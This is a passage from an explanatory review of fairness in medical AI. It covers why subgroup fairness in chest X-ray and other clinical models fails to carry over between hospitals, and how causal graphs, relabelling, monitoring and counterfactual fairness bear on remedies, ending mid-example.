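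Four kinds of shift between hospitals matter most here. Hospitals can differ in patient mix, the share of patients in each subgroup. A disease can be more prevalent at one hospital than at another, even within a subgroup. Hospitals can also record diagnoses differently, and they can use different scanners and imaging views. For example, the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* describes an MRI model that was less accurate on scanners from other manufacturers than on GE scanners.

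In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used six public chest X-ray collections to test whether fairness carries over. Five appear below; the sixth, SIIM, has labels only for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

| Collection | Location | Over 80 | Frontal views | Effusion | "No finding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 15.1% | 64.5% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
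| CheXpert | Stanford | 16.0% | 85.5% | 38.6% | 10.0% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 0.9% | 100% | 11.9% | 53.8% |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 22.6% | 69.1% | 5.9% | 34.9% |
| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi | 5.1% | 100% | 7.5% | 41.2% |

The labels differ in origin too. Radiologists annotated VinDr-CXR, for example, while software extracted the labels in MIMIC-CXR from written reports.

### Which shifts break which criteria

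A subgroup's sensitivity is an average over the forms that the disease takes in that subgroup:

sensitivity in g = Σ_k (share of ill patients in g with form k) · (sensitivity for form k)

Suppose a network detects 90% of large effusions and 60% of small ones, in both women and men. At the first hospital, half of the effusions in each sex are large, so sensitivity is 75% for both. At the second, 70% of men's effusions but only 30% of women's are large, so the same network has a sensitivity of 81% for men and 69% for women.

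Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out when a criterion does carry over. Equalized odds does if patients with the same diagnosis in the same subgroup have the same distribution of input data at both hospitals. Demographic parity does if the input data have the same distribution within each subgroup, whatever the diagnosis. When only one thing changes between the hospitals, the consequences are as follows:

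| What changes | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Calibration within subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in each subgroup | carries over | carries over | carries over |
| Prevalence within subgroups | carries over | can fail | can fail |
| Imaging equipment | can fail | can fail | can fail |
| How doctors or software assign labels | can fail | carries over | can fail |

The second row assumes that ill patients look the same at both hospitals and that one hospital just has more of them. Even then, the scores become misleading. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, a patient with a calibrated score of 20% at the first hospital would have a risk of about 49% at the second. The first row holds only for the attribute that defines the subgroups, so a gap by sex can still change if the women at the new hospital are older than the men.

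Real image collections differ in several ways at once. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between collections in every type of distribution they examined, although with so many images even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

### What happened to 3,456 chest X-ray networks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for every combination of:

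- four labels (effusion, cardiomegaly, pneumothorax and "no finding")
- four sensitive attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together)
- six algorithms (ordinary training, resampling, group DRO, DANN, CDANN and a method that averages a network's weights during training)
- 12 training settings
- three random seeds

They measured the fairness gap as the difference between two subgroups in the share of ill patients whom the network missed. For "no finding", a miss meant labelling an ill patient healthy. They compared patients over 80 with those aged 18 to 40, Black patients with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men.

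On other patients from the same Boston hospital, ordinary networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Differences in prevalence did not fully explain the gaps. When the researchers rebalanced the test patients so that every combination of age and race had the same prevalence, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

For cardiomegaly, the gap between age groups was 20 points with ordinary training. Some networks trained with group DRO or DANN closed the gap and had a similar AUROC, but a similar AUROC doesn't show whether they closed it by missing fewer patients in the worse-served group or more in the other.

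For "no finding", the networks with smaller gaps in missed illness tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The researchers used the expected calibration error, which sorts patients into bands by score and averages the distance between the predicted and observed frequencies. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. This is the conflict between equal error rates and calibration that arises when prevalence differs between subgroups. The fairer networks also had lower average precision, a measure of how often flags are correct across thresholds.

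The researchers then merged the other five collections into one external test set. For each of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, they measured the correlation between the networks' results in Boston and their results on the external set. For overall AUROC, the correlation was high in all 16. For fairness, it was 0.98 for effusion by age but −0.50 for pneumothorax by sex and race. It was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another three. In the five negative cases, a developer who chose a network for its small gap in Boston would tend to get a larger gap elsewhere.

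Merging the collections makes some of these results harder to interpret. By the published counts, CheXpert and PadChest supply about 98% of the external images of patients over 80, while the NIH supplies about two-fifths of the images of patients aged 18 to 40. A gap between age groups in the merged data therefore partly reflects differences between hospitals. The results for race come from CheXpert alone, because no other external collection records race.

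The COVID-19 test that Yang, Soltan and colleagues trained at Oxford also suggests that fairness may not carry over to another hospital. Hiding ethnicity clearly narrowed the spread in true positive rates across ethnic groups only at Oxford.

### Where an external gap comes from

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also split the gap at a new hospital into parts. Let w and m be the shares of ill women and ill men whom a network labels "no finding", with S for the training hospital and T for the new one. The gap at the new hospital is w_T − m_T. Adding and subtracting the rates at the training hospital gives

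w_T − m_T = (w_S − m_S) + (w_T − w_S) − (m_T − m_S)

The external gap is therefore the original gap, plus the change for women, minus the change for men. If both rates rise by 5 points, the network is worse for both groups but the gap stays the same.

The researchers applied this to an ordinary network that they had trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR. The original gap was −0.1 points and not significant. At the new hospital, the rate of missed illness rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and the reported gap was 3.2 points. But the parts add up to only 3.0:

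−0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0

The preprint and the published version give the same figures. Rounding could bring the sum to 3.15 at most. The figures would match exactly if the original gap were +0.1, so the minus sign may be a mistake. Either way, almost all of the external gap comes from the larger rise among women, and a perfect fairness correction at Stanford would have changed it by only about a tenth of a point.

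The decomposition does not explain why the rate rose more for women. Part of the rise in both rates may come from the thresholds, which the researchers chose separately for each dataset to maximise the F1 score. That score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and depends on prevalence, and "no finding" is four times as common in MIMIC-CXR as in CheXpert. The calculation also requires diagnoses from the new hospital, so developers can't use it to predict a gap before testing the network there.

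### Choosing a network without data from the new hospital

Developers often have to choose a network before they have any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice from Boston data alone. They first discarded networks whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary network. They then compared each rule's choice with the network that had the smallest gap at the new site, across 42 combinations of external collection, label and attribute.

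Choosing the network whose representation contained the least information about the sensitive attribute gave smaller gaps at other sites, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. In a separate comparison of the six algorithms, DANN, which trains the representation to hide the subgroup, had the smallest average gap at the external sites.

The advantage is less certain than the published p-values suggest. These p-values are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but the test the researchers name cannot produce a value below about 10⁻²⁴ from two sets of 42 results. The researchers must have applied it to their 1,000 resamples of the results, and drawing more resamples would lower the p-value without adding any evidence. The advantage may also be small. In the MIT News article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton describes the adversarial networks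 as only "slightly" fairer on new patients than those trained with methods such as group DRO.

One plausible reason low encoding would help is that a small gap can result from two effects that cancel out. Suppose older patients at the training hospital have blurrier X-rays, which lowers a network's sensitivity for them by 10 points, but the network's use of age raises it by 10 points, so the gap is zero. At a hospital where everyone's X-rays are equally sharp, only the second effect remains, and the gap is 10 points. A network that ignores age would have a gap of 10 points at the first hospital and none at the second.

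The other reason is chance. Each combination of label and attribute had 216 networks, and the gaps depend on a limited number of ill patients. The smallest measured gap is probably partly due to chance, and that part would not carry over to new patients.

This finding can be reconciled with the shortcut tests of Brown and colleagues, in which two sets of networks encoded age about equally well but had gaps that differed 24-fold. Those two sets were trained on different data, and age predicted the disease in only one of the datasets. The selection rule instead compares networks trained for the same task on the same patients. Among these, a network that encodes little about age has little age information to use, so its errors depend less on whether age and disease are linked in the same way elsewhere. Low encoding therefore gives some protection if that link changes. A network that encodes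 a lot about age may or may not use it, so high encoding is only weak evidence of harm.

The rule also describes an average over 42 cases, so it can fail in individual cases. For the "abnormal" label in Brown and colleagues' study, the networks that encoded age more strongly were fairer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues themselves say that when a characteristic causes a disease, as sex does for breast cancer, developers should not remove all of a model's dependence on it.

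### A correction that failed within one hospital

Schrouff and colleagues studied two cases in which fairness did not carry over. The first was a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs, trained on 12,024 cases from 17 clinics in two US states. They counted the network as correct if the true condition was among its top three predictions. On US patients, accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points, which most people would consider fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points.

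To find out what had changed, they drew a causal graph in which age and sex influence the skin condition, and all three influence the photographs. For each variable, they reweighted the cases so that its causes had the same distribution in both countries, then tested whether the variable still differed. For instance, if some conditions were more common in Colombia only because the patients were older, reweighting by age would remove the difference.

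The US and Colombian data differed in everything except the sex ratio. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 categories of skin condition still differed in frequency after adjustment for age and sex. The photographs also differed between the two datasets for patients with the same condition. For one common growth in women over 65, the median case had three photographs in the US data and five in the Colombian data.

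In the second case, the age groups with the least accurate predictions changed between units of the same hospital. The researchers trained a network to predict stays of more than three days, using 80% of the records of 17,641 patients from the general intensive-care units of a Boston hospital. They tested it on some of the remaining patients and on 10,442 patients from the hospital's cardiac units. Accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both places, but predictions for patients aged 45 to 64 were among the less accurate in the general units and among the more accurate in the cardiac units.

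The researchers then adjusted the network's predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age in the general units. The equalized odds gap there fell almost to zero, and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points, probably because it favoured age groups that were already better served there.

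Age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments differed between the two kinds of unit. The reason for admission, which the network did not receive, probably caused most of these differences. The tests found no significant direct change in laboratory results or in the outcome, but Schrouff and colleagues warn that this does not prove stability, because tests on small samples can miss a real change. They recommend using the tests to find problems, not to certify that a variable is safe.

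### Building a model from stable inputs

If developers know in advance what will change, they can leave out the inputs that the change affects. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu from a person's age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Patients report their own temperature at some sites, and clinicians measure it at others. Temperature is a useful predictor at any one site, but its relationship with flu changes between sites, so age group and exposure are safer inputs.

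Their method looks for a set of inputs that meets two conditions:

1. Among patients with the same values of these inputs, the risk of disease is the same at every hospital.
2. Among patients with the same diagnosis in the same subgroup, these inputs have the same distribution at every hospital.

The first condition keeps the prediction rule valid, and the second keeps equalized odds valid. Developers draw a causal graph that marks what they expect to change. They rank every possible set of inputs by its error at the training hospital, from lowest to highest, and choose the first one that the graph shows to be safe. Then they train a model on those inputs with an ordinary fairness constraint. If no set qualifies, the method returns no model.

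In simulations of the flu example, a model with all three inputs lost accuracy as the sites became less alike. Dropping temperature kept accuracy stable but left large violations of equalized odds. Dropping temperature and adding the fairness constraint solved both problems. When the sites differed only slightly, however, this last model was less accurate than it could have been, because dropping temperature protects against larger differences but removes a useful input.

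Singh and colleagues also tested the method on acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, with records of about 24,000 intensive-care patients. They created the shift by removing half of the women from the training data and deleting the results of a kidney-related blood test for half of the test patients. Their method left out that blood test. Adding the fairness constraint then reduced the violation of equalized odds between women and men by 47% and lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.8%. The result is promising, but all the patients came from one database and the researchers knew exactly what had changed. They also filled in the deleted results with average values, so the experiment partly measures how well models handle missing data.

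The method is hard to apply in practice. It cannot handle a change that directly affects the outcome, such as a new way of recording the diagnosis. Schrouff and colleagues found that no input qualified in their intensive-care data, because the type of unit affected too many variables. The search also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have over a million possible subsets, and the intensive-care network had 59,351 inputs. The approach makes little sense for images, because a single pixel has no stable medical meaning that would give a developer a reason to keep or drop it.

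### Learning stable features from one group

Another approach is to have a network learn stable features for itself. Lu and Xu (2026) tried this in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, predicting which patients with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Their records come from 130 US hospitals, but they tested transfer between racial groups rather than between hospitals, training each network on patients of one group and testing it on three others. They leave tests at different hospitals to future work.

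Their method first trains a diffusion model to generate artificial records that balance the training data. The network then learns a representation that is meant to keep what is stable and separate it from what varies between groups. A penalty pulls real and generated patients together:

penalty = average of |z_i − z_j|² over every real patient i and generated patient j

where z is a patient's representation. This penalty does not measure whether the two sets of patients have the same distribution. If the real patients have representations of 0 and 1 and the generated patients also have 0 and 1, the sets match perfectly, yet the penalty is 0.5. It reaches zero only when every patient has the same representation, which would make prediction impossible. The generated records also come from the same racial group as the real ones, so the training data contain no information about which features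 vary between groups. Lu and Xu say that they do not claim to identify true causal variables, and "causal-invariant" describes the aim of the method better than what it demonstrably learns.

The reported improvements are large. With Black patients as the training group, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.182 in a basic version of the network to 0.057 in the full version. Even the basic version beat all five established methods, but this is weak evidence because 57 of those methods' 60 AUROCs were below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

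Compared with that basic version, the full method raised the AUROC by only about 0.02 on average. Accuracy rose much more, but mostly because the scores moved relative to the threshold. For example, when Lu and Xu trained on Asian patients and tested on Black patients, accuracy rose from 11% to 45% while the AUROC stayed at 0.546. Reversing every prediction of the basic version would have given an accuracy of 89%. A hospital could probably get much of the improvement by choosing a better threshold.

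Ktena and colleagues found that adding synthetic images to the training data improved accuracy for underrepresented groups, especially on data from sources not used in training.

### Testing and monitoring at the hospital

Since no training method reliably makes fairness carry over, hospitals have to check it themselves. Yang, Zhang and colleagues advise them to test any outside network on their own patients, and to train their own network if they have enough data. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation and relied on the developer's own assessment. It had by then authorised 882 AI-enabled devices, 671 of them for radiology.

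A hospital can first test the model on past patients whose diagnoses it knows, and compare subgroups' calibration and their error rates at the threshold it plans to use. The main obstacle is sample size, because a subgroup's measured sensitivity is very uncertain when only a few dozen of its patients are ill. Smaller hospitals may need to combine several years of records or pool results with similar hospitals, which can hide differences between years or sites.

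Schrouff and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the network runs on current patients without influencing their care. This reveals problems with live data that old records may not contain. It also prevents treatment prompted by the network from distorting the evaluation. Once doctors act on the flags, a correctly flagged patient may receive treatment and avoid the outcome, and the flag will then look like a false alarm in the records. If the trial reveals a gap, the hospital can retrain the network on local data or decide not to use it.

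A network that passes a fairness check can still become unfair later. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) calls this fairness drift, where performance changes over time by different amounts in different subgroups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues measured it in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), using 1,739,666 surgical cases from hospitals for US veterans. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days of surgery, then checked the models by race and by sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

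The gaps drifted in both the original models and the versions that the researchers updated. Updating affected overall performance more than the gaps. When the gaps were stable, an update could widen them, narrow them or leave them unchanged. When they were already drifting, some updates restored fairness and others made the disparity worse. The researchers designed the updates to maintain performance for the whole population, without protecting any particular subgroup. The models were not deep networks, but the same problem can arise whenever developers retrain a model for average performance. A hospital should therefore repeat its subgroup tests after every update, even one that improves overall results.

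Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A hospital that tests three outcomes for gaps by race and by sex every quarter makes 240 comparisons in ten years. Even if nothing changed, about 12 would be significant at the 5% level. Waiting for a gap to persist over several quarters reduces false alarms, but exposes patients to the gap for longer when it is real. The 2022 article lists as open questions how to test for such changes, how to update a model without neglecting some patients, and when a hospital should pause the tool because its fairness has changed.

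## Using causal diagrams to choose a remedy

The right remedy for a gap between subgroups depends on its cause, which developers cannot identify from error rates alone. They can set out their assumptions about causes in a diagram called a causal graph and use it to work out which remedy fits. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) recommended this kind of reasoning because it makes decisions about data collection, labelling and training easier to scrutinise.

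### How to read a causal graph

Each arrow in a causal graph runs from a cause to an effect. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, a paper that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2024, introduce the idea with four variables:

- age → deafness
- age → bladder cancer
- smoking → bladder cancer

The last arrow means that if people smoked less, fewer would get bladder cancer. No arrow runs the other way, because getting cancer does not cause people to start smoking. A missing arrow is also an assumption, and the lack of one from age to smoking means that age is assumed to have no effect on smoking.

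The graph also implies which variables should be associated in the data. Deafness and bladder cancer have a common cause, age, so deaf people will have bladder cancer more often, although neither condition causes the other. Among people of the same age, the association disappears. Age and smoking have a common effect, bladder cancer. They are unrelated in the general population but can become associated in a dataset that includes only people with bladder cancer.

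Suppose bladder cancer affects 1 in 1,000 younger non-smokers, 4 in 1,000 younger smokers, 4 in 1,000 older non-smokers and 7 in 1,000 older smokers. The four groups are equally large, so half of each age group smokes. Among the patients, however, 4 in 5 younger people smoke (80%), but only 7 in 11 older people do (64%). A researcher who had only a cancer clinic's records might conclude that older people smoke less. Medical datasets contain only people who reached a hospital, so any characteristic that affects who gets there can create a false association in the same way.

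Data can contradict a causal graph, but they rarely show which graph is correct. If two variables are associated, for instance, either could cause the other. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) stresses that neither more data nor a more sophisticated network can settle such questions without causal assumptions.

### Three kinds of dataset bias

Jones and colleagues divide the content of a medical image into disease features, such as a tumour, and group features, such as skin pigmentation. Their simplest graph has three arrows:

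- condition → disease features
- condition → recorded label
- sensitive attribute → group features

No path connects the group features to the label, so a network that already uses the disease features gains nothing from the group features. Jones and colleagues define an unbiased dataset by this condition:

P(label | disease features, group features) = P(label | disease features)

A badly trained network could still serve some subgroups worse, but the data would not be the reason. The condition fails if the sensitive attribute also affects the condition, the disease features or the label:

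| Disparity | Added arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | attribute → condition | The disease is more common in one subgroup |
| Presentation | attribute → disease features | The same disease looks different |
| Annotation | attribute → label | The same disease receives a different label |

Selection into the dataset can produce the same disparities without a direct arrow. In every case, group features help predict the label in the training data, so a model trained in the ordinary way tends to use them.

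Jones and colleagues call a causal path fair if the model should use the information it carries, and unfair if it should not. As a rough test, they suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which doctors would use the model, and judging whether the path would still exist. For each disparity, they give a fair and an unfair case that one could not distinguish using the data alone.

### Paired cases with different remedies

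Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so a network that detects it from brain scans benefits from recognising signs of age. The link between age and the disease will hold wherever doctors use the network, so ordinary training is suitable. Resampling the data until prevalence is equal at every age, or hiding age through adversarial training, would discard a real risk factor. If the network cannot judge age well from the scan, developers may need to supply it as an input.

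Jones and colleagues pair this with a network that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions, where some racial groups have less access to dermatologists. Suppose two groups each include 1,000 people with a suspicious lesion, 100 of whom have cancer. Everyone in group A reaches a clinic, but in group B only 80 people with cancer and 360 without it do. The true prevalence is 10% in both groups, but the recorded prevalence is 10% in A and 18% in B. If a certain appearance multiplies the odds of cancer by 9, a network calibrated to these data predicts a 50% risk of cancer for a lesion with that appearance in A and a 67% risk in B.

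Resampling suits this case. Counting B's cancer patients 1.25 times each and its healthy patients 2.5 times each restores the true prevalence, and both risks become 50%. Developers can calculate these weights only if they know who did not reach the clinic. Jones and colleagues also consider adversarial training potentially suitable. It would give both lesions the same score, but that score would be about 56%, because hiding race does not correct the prevalence in the combined data. Relabelling would not help because the biopsies are correct.

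Breast cancer is the fair case for presentation, because it looks different in men and women due to natural differences in breast density. Ordinary training is again suitable, possibly with sex as an input. Resampling can show the network men's images more often, but hiding sex would remove information needed to interpret them. The cancer may also be harder to detect in one sex, so unequal error rates would not prove that the training was flawed.

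In the unfair case, doctors in one area refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors in another. The patients referred later have more advanced disease, and each image contains traces of the scanner used in that area. A network can learn to associate one scanner with advanced disease and the other with early disease, which would cause errors once the referral policies matched. Resampling can't supply images of early disease that nobody took, and new labels don't help if the diagnoses are right. Adversarial training could remove the scanner's traces but might also remove signs of disease. In 2023, Jones and colleagues thought it unclear whether any method could solve this problem in general without better data.

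Their example of fair annotation is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Doctors may give different diagnoses to two patients of different ages with the same CT findings, because the frequency of osteoporosis and similar diseases varies with age. A network trained in the ordinary way reproduces this practice, which is acceptable if the hospital using it follows the same diagnostic criteria. In the unfair case, a language model extracts labels from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in Spanish reports than in English ones. Neither resampling the data nor hiding the patients' location would correct these labels. Developers need to relabel the images by one consistent standard, including those in the test set.

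### When health cost stands in for health need

The best-documented case of a biased label comes from a commercial program that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Health systems apply such programs to about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for extra care and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

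The score was nearly fair as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

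Hospitals spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers, such as transport and jobs, and to discrimination and mistrust. In a causal graph, health need affects cost, but so does race, through access to care and treatment. Using cost as the label for need creates an annotation disparity, and the path from race to cost is unfair because it does not reflect need.

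To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No model achieved this, because the simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which a model would have to predict. A fairer guide to what relabelling can do is their second experiment, in which they trained three models on the same records to predict different labels:

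| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label almost doubled the share of Black patients and helped identify more illness, but it made cost predictions less accurate. Doctors' judgment corrected much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores.

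The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The remaining bias may be larger than measured, because records include a chronic condition only after it is diagnosed, and patients with poor access to care have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

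### Why equal errors can preserve the harm

Fairness constraints on error rates would not have corrected this program, because they compare the network with the label. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 with high health needs. In group A, all 200 have high costs. In group B, only 120 do, because the other 80 cannot get care. A network predicts high cost perfectly:

| | Group A | Group B |
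|---|---|---|
| People with high need | 200 | 200 |
| People flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Sensitivity for high cost | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate for high cost | 0% | 0% |
| Sensitivity for high need | 100% | 60% |

With cost as the label, the network satisfies equalized odds exactly, so an equalized odds penalty would be zero. If a developer improves the network so that it also finds the 80 missed people, they count as false positives because they did not have high costs. The false positive rate in B rises to 9% (80 of 880), while the rate in A stays at zero. The penalty would therefore push the network back towards missing these people.

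Demographic parity does not depend on the label, so it would require the network to flag more people in B. But a network trained on cost would choose those people by their expected cost, which predicts need poorly in this group. Flagging an equal share of each group would also be the wrong target, because Black patients in the hospital's data averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients.

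### Testing the claim that no method suits every bias

Jones and colleagues conclude that no method can correct every kind of dataset bias. Their argument has three steps:

1. Different causal graphs can produce the same data.
2. A remedy that is right for one of those graphs can be wrong for another.
3. A method that uses only the data must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong in at least one.

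The skin lesion example fits this argument. A recorded prevalence of 10% in one group and 18% in the other could come from unequal access or from a real difference in disease. The risk for the lesion in group B is 50% if the cause is unequal access and 67% if it is a real difference, so no single score can be right in both cases. The argument is sound, but it applies only to methods that rely on the data alone. One method might still work for most hospital datasets, or outside knowledge might identify the right graph.

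Later experiments support the conclusion but conflict with part of the 2023 advice. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) altered five imaging datasets by taking half of the ill patients in one subgroup and either blurring their images, removing them or labelling them healthy. They then tested networks on unaltered images. Adversarial training beat ordinary training only when images had been blurred, and only if the subgroup was easy to recognise. It offered little benefit when ill patients had been removed, although the earlier paper had described it as promising for this kind of prevalence disparity. Artificial blur is simpler than late referral, so the result does not show that adversarial training would solve the ultrasound case.

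The same paper proves that hiding a sensitive attribute cannot help when test patients come from the same distribution as training patients. Any information that ordinary training would use must help to predict the label in the training data. It helps equally in the test data, so removing it to hide the attribute makes predictions worse. This may explain why alignment methods did so poorly in benchmarks. The proof assumes that ordinary networks encode only useful information, but the networks of Parikh and colleagues encoded far more about sex than they needed, which suggests that the assumption does not always hold.

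How easily a network can recognise a subgroup also determines how much damage wrong labels do. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report that networks could identify sex with an AUROC of 0.64 from retinal photographs and 0.99 from chest X-rays. The researchers labelled 25% of the ill patients in one subgroup as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly only where the AUROC for recognising the subgroup was above 0.9, and mainly for the mislabelled subgroup. The reason follows from the law of total probability:

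P(label | image) = Σ_g P(label | image, group g) · P(group g | image)

Suppose a finding means an 80% risk of disease, but wrong labels lower the recorded risk to 60% in a subgroup that makes up 30% of patients with the finding. A network that can recognise the subgroup predicts 60% for its patients and 80% for the others, while a network that cannot predicts 74% for everyone. Hiding the subgroup spreads the labelling error across all these patients without removing it.

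Two methods from 2026 test the claim from opposite directions. One is a narrow method that works well when developers know the cause. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied networks that detect a collapsed lung partly by recognising the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others had none. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern and 0.23 on images that reversed it. The researchers then recalibrated the scores for patients with and without a drain separately, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. In terms of odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), this means

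new odds = old odds × (odds of the common prevalence / odds of the group's prevalence)

If half of all patients are ill, including 75% of those with a drain and 25% of those without, recalibration would change a score equal to the prevalence in either group to 50%. After recalibration, the AUROC was 0.73 on both kinds of test image, higher than with the tested methods that hide the drain from the representation. However, the test set had only 100 images, and a hospital must know whether each patient has a drain. The method also depends on the judgment that the drain is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Applied to age and Alzheimer's disease, the same recalibration would remove the effect of a real risk factor from the scores.

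In *CIPHER*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) aim for a more general method. Their causal graph contains four paths by which a sensitive attribute can affect a medical image, and they use an image generator to intervene on all four. The generator creates new images for chosen diseases and subgroups, and edits real images to change either the disease or the subgroup. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection not used to train the classifier, the method reduced the AUROC gap by 36% for age and 44% for race, compared with adding images generated from the disease label alone. Average AUROC rose by 0.001.

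The results are promising, but they do not refute Jones and colleagues. The graph has no path from the sensitive attribute to a wrong label, so the generator would learn any labelling errors. The graph also does not separate fair paths from unfair ones, although some differences between groups in how disease looks are real. It is also unclear how much the causal part of such generators contributes. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) notes that there is little systematic evidence on when causal generation reduces bias more than simpler methods do.

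### When people disagree about the paths or the graph

The test of imagining an unbiased setting works best for wrong labels and scanner traces, which have no medical meaning. It is harder to apply when an injustice has changed who is actually ill. In the skin lesion example, access to dermatologists may remain unequal for years. If it does, a patient from group B who reaches the clinic with that lesion has a 67% risk, but a model built for an imagined fair world would estimate it at 50%.

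Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe a similar danger in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*. If unequal access to care has led to a higher rate of kidney failure among the Black patients in a dataset, demographic parity could reduce the number of them the model flags. Jones and colleagues recommend monitoring measures such as demographic parity when a path is unfair, but that advice seems wrong for an individual diagnosis if the unfair path has made the patient more likely to be ill. The hospital should correct the unequal access and keep the risk estimate accurate for its current patients.

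The test also doesn't specify who should judge the paths. Jones and colleagues suggest involving experts in the disease and a medical ethicist. An ethicist can clarify the choice, but has no special authority to decide for patients whether, say, a difference linked to poverty should affect their scores. Jones and colleagues offer no procedure for resolving disagreement, but argue that every method involves these judgments anyway, so stating them openly is an improvement. This is a good reason to draw the graph, but it doesn't show that a particular team's graph should be trusted.

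The way a team defines its variables can also hide a dispute. Mesinovic and colleagues observe that a causal relationship at one level of detail may not hold at another. A single variable called "race" can combine income, insurance, distance from a hospital and ancestry, some of which may belong to fair paths and others to unfair ones. They also warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal language without evidence to support it.

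In the dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays, researchers disagree about which causal diagram is correct. When the diagram is uncertain, developers can gather evidence on each arrow separately. They can have several doctors relabel a sample from every subgroup to test for annotation disparities, and compare the stage of disease at the first scan to test for differences in presentation. Referral records can show who never reached the hospital.

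If the evidence does not show which graph is correct, developers can calculate which treatment each graph implies. With a biopsy threshold of 10%, the lesion with a risk of either 50% or 67% needs a biopsy under both graphs. But a patient in group B whose risk is 8% if the recorded difference comes only from unequal access, and 15% if it is real, would meet the threshold only if the difference is real. For that patient, the decision depends on whether a missed cancer would be worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

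## Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Researchers also use causal graphs to define fairness. Equalized odds and the other group criteria compare averages, so a network can satisfy them and still treat some individuals differently because of their race or sex. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed that a prediction is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

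### Computing a counterfactual

The criterion needs more than a graph. It needs a causal model, which adds an equation for each observed variable and a set of background variables that nobody observes. If x is a patient's data, a is the actual value of the sensitive attribute and a′ is any other value, counterfactual fairness requires

P(Ŷ_a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | x, a)

where Ŷ_a′ is the prediction for the same patient after the attribute changes to a′.

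As a hypothetical example, suppose that a patient's creatinine level is 65 + U for women and 85 + U for men, because men tend to have more muscle. The background variable U reflects how badly the kidneys are working. A woman has a level of 95. Computing her counterfactual takes three steps:

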